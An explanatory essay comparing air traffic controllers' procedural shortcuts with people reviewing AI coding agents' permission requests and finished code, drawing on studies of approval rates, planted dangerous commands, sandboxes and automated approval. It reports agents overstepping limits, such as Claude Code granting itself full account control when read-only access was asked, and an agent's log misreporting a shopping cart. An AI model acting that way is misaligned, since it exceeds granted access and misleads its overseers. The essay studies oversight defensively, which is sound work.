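Hollnagel and EUROCONTROL want organisations to support useful adjustments. The tower controllers who gave headings without calling had found a better arrangement than the official procedure. Enforcing the procedure would have restored six minutes of telephone calls to a busy hour, perhaps leaving controllers less time to look at the runway. In the foreword to EUROCONTROL's white paper on systems thinking, Flon accepts that organisations must "draw clear lines" between what is acceptable and what is not, but he argues that rigid regulation destroys people's capacity to adapt. According to the white paper, controllers nearly always take part in reporting a problem but seem to be less and less involved in analysing it and choosing the remedy. Organisations may therefore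 forbid a shortcut without involving the people who know what it is for.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the strongest reason for distrusting such adjustments. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she studied the loss of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Each time they judged the damage acceptable, and each judgement became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had followed their organisation's procedures rather than recklessly breaking rules, and had shared its view of what was normal, so they could not see how far their standards had moved.

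On her account, the people who use a familiar shortcut every day are the least able to judge it. The side-by-side landings at San Francisco may be an example. They had gone on for years when an internal FAA review found that they did not match the agency's own separation standards, and an FAA spokesman could not say why they had been allowed. That doesn't prove that standards slipped gradually, since someone may once have approved the landings for good reasons that were later lost.

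Hollnagel could reply that "deviance" assumes the rule was right, and that people tolerate many departures from procedure that never cause harm and get little attention. Vaughan began with a disaster and looked back, so her study can show how a bad precedent grows but not how often tolerated precedents turn out badly. EUROCONTROL is closer to Vaughan's view than this exchange suggests. In their paper on safety surveys, EUROCONTROL and the FAA warn of a "drift into danger" through small changes that gradually become normal, and recommend surveys partly to detect it.

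Nancy Leveson, the engineer who disputed Hollnagel's account of earlier safety work, would object that both sides leave too much to the controller. She treats safety as a matter of control, in which designers should identify the conditions that must never occur and arrange the equipment, airspace and jobs to prevent them. For example, if helicopters are kept out of the path of landing jets, controllers don't have to judge whether one can cross safely.

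Another of Henry's cases supports her. Controllers had long complained about an unstructured piece of airspace called the BAY sector, but incident reports did little to support them. NOSS observers recorded more errors and undesired states there than in other sectors. At the staff's suggestion, managers set aside an area for parachuting, introduced a circular flow of traffic and enlarged the controlled airspace. Later surveys indicated that these changes had largely succeeded in making the sector less complex. The FAA made another change that did not require anyone to be more careful when it lowered the circuit that aircraft fly around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, by 200 feet. Preliminary data showed fewer collision alerts aboard aircraft landing at neighbouring Burbank.

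Hollnagel answers that a constraint often moves the trade-off somewhere else. Radar separation, for example, gives the controller work that a helicopter pilot used to do. The exceptions still require people to communicate. After communication problems in August 2026 involving the president's helicopter and a regional jet near the Washington airport, the FAA added a backup notification (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Adds Backup Alert for Marine One Departures*). Vaughan could add that constraints also wear away. Helicopters on Route 4, for example, often flew above its height limit.

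Leveson has a good reply about Route 4, where the limit left too little room even when everyone obeyed it. She holds that a constraint also needs feedback to show that it still works. Her approach is the most convincing of the three where an oversight could kill people before anyone noticed it, as on a runway or beneath a landing jet. It is less useful for most of what controllers shorten, such as briefings and radio phrases, because nobody can redesign the airspace for each of those. For these, a supervisor does better to follow Hollnagel and make the good shortcuts official, but Vaughan's warning is a reason to write down their limits and set a date to review them.

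### Evidence that would separate them

The three views predict different results when a supervisor acts on a shortcut. If Hollnagel is right, forbidding a shortcut should make controllers do some other check less thoroughly or slow traffic down, and observers could look for both effects. If controllers start scanning every runway and nothing else suffers, they had been skipping the scan out of habit, not because they needed the time.

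Vaughan's account predicts that a tolerated shortcut will spread beyond the conditions that made it safe. To test this, observers could return to the tower a year after the letter of agreement and compare the headings controllers use with those the letter allows. Her prediction would be supported if controllers were again improvising headings without calling. If they had kept to the list, that would show only that this particular shortcut had not spread.

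If Leveson is right, removing a hazard should reduce dangerous encounters even if controllers check no more carefully than before. Results from the BAY sector and Van Nuys suggest this, although one concerns complexity and the other is preliminary. A fair test would also compare redesign with training alone at similar units.

The national ban on visual separation is a chance to collect such evidence. The FAA could compare how often helicopters and airplanes came within 500 feet of each other, per crossing, before and after March 2026, and observe whether controllers now spend less time on other checks. In its notice, the FAA calls the ban "an effective mitigation" but gives no figures. According to Ryan (2026), in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the National Academies found in November 2026 that the FAA had not consistently evaluated whether its corrective actions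 worked. The National Academies committee wants a public assessment of safety and capacity at the Washington airport, including controllers' workload, before Congress allows any more flights there.

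## What this means for people who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that works towards a goal in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and searching the web. A person often has to approve these steps or accept the finished work. Like a controller, this reviewer is responsible for more than they have time to check. Most research so far concerns programmers who use agents to write code.

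### Permission requests and finished work

An agent may stop to ask permission to run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service. To check the request fully, the reviewer has to work out what the action will do, whether the task calls for it, and whether anyone could undo it.

The request itself often doesn't contain the answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so the reviewer would have to read the script.

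The reviewer also has to remember what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account. A reviewer who knew only that the task involved granting access might have seen nothing wrong.

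When the agent finishes, someone has to accept or reject the result. In programming, the result is usually a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague is supposed to read before anyone adds them to the shared code. To check it fully, the colleague has to work out how the code could break each requirement, then test those cases or read the code that handles them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used a billing program as one of its test cases. The program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not show this, but a reviewer who entered a charge of 10 and a refund of 10 would see a balance of 10 instead of zero.

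### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 permission requests a day and fully checking each one takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 6 hours 40 minutes, which leaves little of the working day for reading the finished code. At five seconds each, they take about 17 minutes. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic writes that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day.

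The reviewer therefore saves more than six hours a day by glancing. Controllers who shorten their radio calls save a few minutes an hour, so the reviewer has a much stronger reason to take the shortcut.

In five seconds a person can recognise a familiar command but can't open a script, so they rely on Hollnagel's ETTO rules. For most single requests, the rule is "It looks fine" or "it is normally OK, there is no need to check". A reviewer who approves a change because a colleague will read the pull request is relying on "it will be checked later by someone else". If the colleague then approves it because the automated tests passed, they are relying on "it has been checked earlier by someone else", and nobody has checked what the tests leave out.

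One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. This resembles the rule "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide", with the agent as the expert.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked depended on time pressure, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much they trusted the agent. Hollnagel would expect this, but we can't tell from people's accounts of their own checking whether they checked less only where it was safe to. In the 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, some people said they had deliberately stopped checking, while others didn't realise they had stopped until something had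 gone wrong.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. The company concludes that many people approve by reflex.

People who approve nearly every action an AI agent requests may well have stopped reading the requests, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of this. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are harmless and useful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent. Similarly, a controller who stops comparing pilots' readbacks with the instructions given is still right nearly all the time, because nearly all readbacks are correct.

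Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of single requests, so they are willing to say no. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the difference doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) has more direct evidence from a much smaller group. Only 3 of its 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to stop the requests.

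People also choose to review fewer requests as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users used fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

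Anthropic explains this by saying that experienced users stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That change would be sensible for someone who is watching the agent. But interruptions might also rise because these users give the agent harder work, or because interrupting is the only way left to reject an action. People who distrust agents may quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

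To show that reviewers check badly, researchers have to mix requests they know to be dangerous with safe ones and count how many of each kind reviewers reject. It would also help to ask reviewers what they thought a command would do, since they might reject a dangerous one by luck, for an irrelevant reason.

### Whether reviewers notice dangerous requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

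The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than programmers at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published the result to support a new product default that replaces most approval requests with an automated check, so the company benefits if human reviewers look bad.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe requests the testers rejected. If they rejected 3 per cent, as ordinary users do, they were more than four times as likely to reject the dangerous request as a safe one. That would mean they were paying some attention, but far too little to be a reliable safeguard.

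Salerno and colleagues tested whether people do better by writing rules in advance (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). In their experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of actions by an agent that went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved each action, left approval to an automated reviewer, or wrote their own rules. They report that the rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative, and that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. A rule could tell the agent to ask first, which returned the person to the same quick decision.

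### Whether reviewers notice mistakes in finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 mistakes.

Few participants skipped checking altogether, as the following counts show. Most went wrong later, in what they chose to check.

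| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In 23 tasks, participants took shortcuts by making only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five other tasks, they had the evidence in front of them but misread it, which is a slip rather than a shortcut.

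Participants usually didn't know they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was a better sign of whether they had caught the mistake. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference may be the time needed to correct it.

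The share of mistakes fixed also varied by task, from 8 per cent in one to 75 per cent in the billing program, so the overall figure of 39 per cent depends on which mistakes the researchers planted.

Agents that use a web browser raise a similar problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use such an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

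In another task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Like the Washington controller, the participant had checked with the source that was wrong.

The researchers then asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, to judge finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong one often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A list of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried one of them out badly.

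### When finished work arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

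The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

People were doing more reviewing than before, even though the share of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. At the shares above, reviewers commented on 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

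The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without a comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, but the pattern fits someone who has a fixed amount of time for close reading and approves the rest more quickly.

Some evidence points the other way. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-made received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance. Reviewers were evidently not approving AI-made code more readily than other code.

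The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise either. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but developers reverse a change only when someone has noticed a problem with it. A flaw like the missing refunds could stay in the program without affecting that share. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so results at other companies may differ.

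### How far reviewers resemble air traffic controllers

Reviewers, like controllers, make many checks that nearly always turn out well, and neither group can learn much from a clean record. If a reviewer has approved 3,000 requests without harm, the risk of harm per approval could still be one in 1,000, by the rule of three. At 200 approvals a day, that would average one harmful approval every five days. The clean record is even weaker evidence if some harm has gone unnoticed.

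The argument that shortcuts are necessary applies less well to reviewers. Busy controllers need shortcuts to keep aircraft apart, because aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks. An agent can usually wait safely for permission, so a reviewer could fully check every request and accept the delay. But the checking would take 6 hours 40 minutes a day, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

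Air traffic organisations can also limit the work that reaches a controller, for example by splitting a sector or cutting the number of landings, as the FAA did at Washington. The software company set a target for producing code, but its capacity to review that code did not keep up. A manager could avoid this by limiting how many pull requests wait for each reviewer, since agents can safely sit idle.

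Controllers also have refresher training and proficiency checks, although Austin's tower had neglected its training for low visibility. Many reviewers have only their general experience of the work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. How often people had used AI agents made no measurable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the result suggests that reviewers need to know the work, and that practice at supervising agents does not replace that knowledge.

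Feedback is uneven in both jobs, but reviewers can wait much longer for it. A controller who misses a conflict will usually see two aircraft converging within minutes. A programmer may learn of a failed test in seconds, but may not learn of a missing refund until a customer complains months later. Participants in the experiment fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The feedback may have helped, but they had also had more practice.

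An agent's routine commands meet Klein and Kahneman's first condition for trusting intuition, a regular environment, much as daily flights do. Code meets it less well, because an agent's wrong code can look as tidy as correct code. Agents also change quickly. The company's developers had access to three new models released between September 2025 and February 2026, and the signs that revealed one model's mistakes might not reveal the next one's.

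Reviewers are worst off when it comes to independent checks. A planning controller and an executive controller share habits, but each can look at the traffic for themselves. A reviewer often relies on tests, summaries and explanations from the agent being reviewed. If the agent has misunderstood the refund rule, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

Even a separate automated check may miss the same things as the person. In Anthropic's test, its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught nearly 15 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 6, or about 5 per cent, of the 116 it let through. If the two had failed independently, people should have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding these human reviewers to the automated check would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

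Reviewers also have an advantage over controllers, because programmers can undo most changes to code. It is reasonable to approve these reversible changes quickly and check them properly later. But a later check doesn't help once an agent has published a password or deleted the only copy of a file.

### Saving checks and strengthening them

The most reliable remedy is to limit what the agent can do so that a check is unnecessary. A sandbox, for example, is a closed-off area where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. In the invented example, that would reduce 200 requests to 32.

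| Arrangement for 200 requests | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|
| Full check of every request | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Glance at every request | 17 minutes |
| Sandbox removes 84 per cent; full check of the other 32 | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| Full check of the 20 riskiest; glance at the other 180 | 55 minutes |
| Full check of 10 chosen at random; glance at the other 190 | 36 minutes |

This is Leveson's approach to safety applied to software. Someone still has to set the sandbox's limits correctly, and may be tempted to widen them whenever they get in the way. Work done inside the sandbox can also be wrong, so the reviewer still has to check the result.

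A permission limited to a narrow purpose also reduces later requests. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, the usual "Always Allow" button gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool from then on, while the researchers' alternative limited each permission to a stated boundary. With that limit, people who press the button just to get rid of a request give the agent much less access.

Version control records every change to a project's files, so many mistakes can be undone. Anthropic cites this as the reason Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without further checks. This turns "it will be checked later by someone else" into an official arrangement, much as the letter of agreement did for departure headings. But somebody has to make the later check, and at the company He and colleagues studied, nobody did for about a third of pull requests.

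Automated approval saves the most time. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on several Claude Code plans, citing the test in which it blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of automatically approved ones. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own approval mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

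That advice is sound only if reviewers have time for a full check, which they do under review by risk. Suppose sorting puts nine in ten dangerous requests among the 20 ranked riskiest, and a full check catches four in five of those. The reviewer would catch at least 72 per cent of all dangerous requests in 55 minutes. This result depends heavily on the sorting, because the reviewer will probably look even less carefully at anything labelled low risk.

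Companies can divide finished work in the same way. He and his colleagues advise them to plan reviewing capacity alongside output, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide beforehand which changes may go through without human review. A company that does this at least chooses which checks to drop, instead of leaving that choice to each reviewer when they are busy.

A clearer display strengthens a check only if it leads the reviewer to better evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found mistakes faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. Permission requests would probably help reviewers more if they showed which files a command will change, rather than the command alone.

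Fully checking a random sample of requests mainly measures how well the glances are working. Checking ten of 200 requests a day stops at most one bad request in 20, but gives 200 full checks over 20 working days. Those checks would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one wrong approval if one in 100 were wrong, but only an 18 per cent chance if one in 1,000 were.

For rarer dangers, an organisation could plant harmless requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and count how many of them reviewers reject. It should use the results as NOSS observers use theirs, to find weak checks, and promise not to punish anyone. It should also repeat the test, because a single planted request might keep reviewers alert only briefly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks that came straight after an obvious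 failure, but 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.
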